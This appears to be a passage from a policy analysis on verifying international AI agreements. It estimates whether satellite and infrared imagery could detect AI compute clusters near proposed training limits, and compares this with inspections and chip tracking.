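*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest training runs in 2024 used about 10²⁵ operations. A 10 MW site with GB200 racks could perform that many in 15 to 17 days.

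A 10 MW cluster of GB200 racks would also have more computing power than the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI says Stargate Abilene will have more than 250 times as much as that supercomputer. Abilene's 400,000 Blackwell GPUs come to about 1 million H100e, so the GPT-4 supercomputer had at most about 4,000 H100e, less than half of what 10 MW can run with GB200 racks.

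At the same 40% of peak speed, the 1.11 million H100e at Colossus 2 could perform 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, more than 100 times as many as the 10 MW site. New Carlisle, the largest site by power, draws more than 100 times the 10 MW limit. A cluster near the limit of detection could therefore repeat the largest training runs of 2024 but could not compete with the largest sites of 2026 on computing alone.

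### Would that be small enough for an agreement?

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training above a certain number of operations. The lowest limit, 10²⁴, is in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre propose 10²⁷. The table shows the smallest cluster that could reach each limit in a year at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. The power figures assume a peak PUE of 1.2.

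| Limit on training | Smallest cluster | Facility power with GB200 | Facility power with Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 40,000 H100e | 40 MW | 20 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 400 H100e | 0.4 MW | 0.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 40 H100e | 0.04 MW | 0.02 MW |

Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, any site that could break the rule within a year would draw more than 10 MW, though with Vera Rubin racks it could draw as little as about 20 MW. A limit of 10²⁵ or lower would also cover clusters that satellites have little chance of distinguishing from ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues set an even lower threshold for monitoring, 16 H100 chips, which two Rubin GPUs match in 8-bit speed.

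Some proposals also limit a cluster's speed, and whether satellites could reveal a cluster at that limit depends on which operations count. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second. If that means 8-bit operations, a Vera Rubin cluster at the limit would draw 2.5 to 2.9 MW, less than the largest site that Clymer's program missed. If it means 16-bit operations, the cluster would draw 11 to 13 MW, and satellites could probably reveal it.

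Koopmanschap and Barten expect clusters to become harder to detect in satellite images for two reasons. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous AI system, so an agreement would have to lower its computing limit over time. Better hardware also fits the same computing into a smaller site.

### Telling AI from other computing

Finding a 10 MW data center doesn't establish that it runs AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 MW, with 70% confidence. This range is probably too low, because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. For data centers above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000.

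Bitcoin mines are also hard to tell apart from AI clusters, because both draw steady power around the clock and need a lot of cooling. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Thermal images, such as SatVu's (2025) image of the Rockdale mine, can show that a site is running but not what it computes.

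In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others and suggest that cooling may be the main difference. But cooling is an unreliable clue, because Stargate Abilene uses the same kind of chillers as ordinary data centers and Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans.

Written evidence confirms AI use at only a small share of sites. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) covers 9,946 facilities worldwide, and 181 observations met its criteria for AI use at a specific site. The researchers left the others unresolved instead of classing them as non-AI, because a company not mentioning its chips is weak evidence that it has none.

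The researchers then trained a statistical model on the facilities' recorded infrastructure. They had confirmed AI sites but no confirmed non-AI sites, only a large group that could contain both, so they used positive-unlabeled learning, a method designed for such data. The model picks out groups of facilities in which evidence of AI use is more common than average. It can help decide which sites to examine first, but the researchers don't treat it as a test of whether a particular site runs AI.

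Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, nearby means less than 10 kilometres apart, and the buildings need not be networked together. Several 10 MW buildings in one town could therefore count as one data center or several, depending on who owns or operates the hardware, which a satellite image doesn't show.

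### What satellites can contribute to an agreement

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellite surveillance. Wasil and colleagues list it among the methods a country can use without another country's consent. They think images with pixels less than a metre wide could reveal specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, and they consider infrared images particularly promising.

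Infrared images are of limited use for finding small clusters. At 10 MW, a cooling plant would cover about 280 square metres, scaled down from the plant for the GB200 cluster of 100,000 H100e. If the plant were 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, it would warm a Landsat pixel by only 0.3 °C, too little to distinguish from the normal variation between roofs, roads and fields. SatVu's sharper sensor would show the plant as about 23 warm pixels. A 1 MW plant would fill only two, enough to show that something is warm but hardly enough to identify it.

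Scher and colleagues see satellites mainly as a way to compare what a country has declared with what it has built. They write that inspectors on the ground would learn more, but that satellites can monitor sites continuously without intruding and can reveal major discrepancies. It is uncertain how large a discrepancy must be for satellites to reveal it, but given Epoch AI's margin of error, analysts may not be able to tell a 100 MW site from a 140 MW one in an image.

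They also point to power lines, which are visible in public images of aluminium smelters and desalination plants with similar power demand. Power lines are a more useful sign for large sites than for those near the 10 MW limit. A local distribution line at about 12,500 volts can carry roughly 10 MW, so a cluster of that size may not need a high-voltage line or its own substation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) says satellite and aerial images, including infrared, could help find undeclared data centers, especially if inspectors can visit suspect sites. A visit can reveal what an image can't, such as which chips a building contains. The paper also proposes checking that a data center matches its declared design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. The agency uses satellite images to evaluate countries' reports and plan inspections.

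The number of inspections allowed could limit how many sites are checked. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW once would take 19 to 74 years. An AI agreement could allow many more visits, but at least 10,000 sites are above 0.1 MW. Satellite images would be most useful for narrowing the list, but they do this best for large sites, which are already the easiest to find.

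For smaller clusters, Baker and colleagues place more weight on whistleblowers and on records of each chip's successive owners, since both can work even when AI development is spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because of distributed training, which uses several sites to train the same model. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of a small or medium site that could take part.

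A facility with 5,000 H100 chips would need 9 to 10 MW, close to the limit of what satellite images can reveal, while one with 5,000 Rubin GPUs would need 22 to 25 MW. The Rubin facility would be easier to see, but it would also have nearly nine times the 8-bit computing capacity.

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so it is easier to track chip production than to find the buildings that receive the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China, without naming the companies, and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Investigators who know which company owns the chips can ask it where they are.
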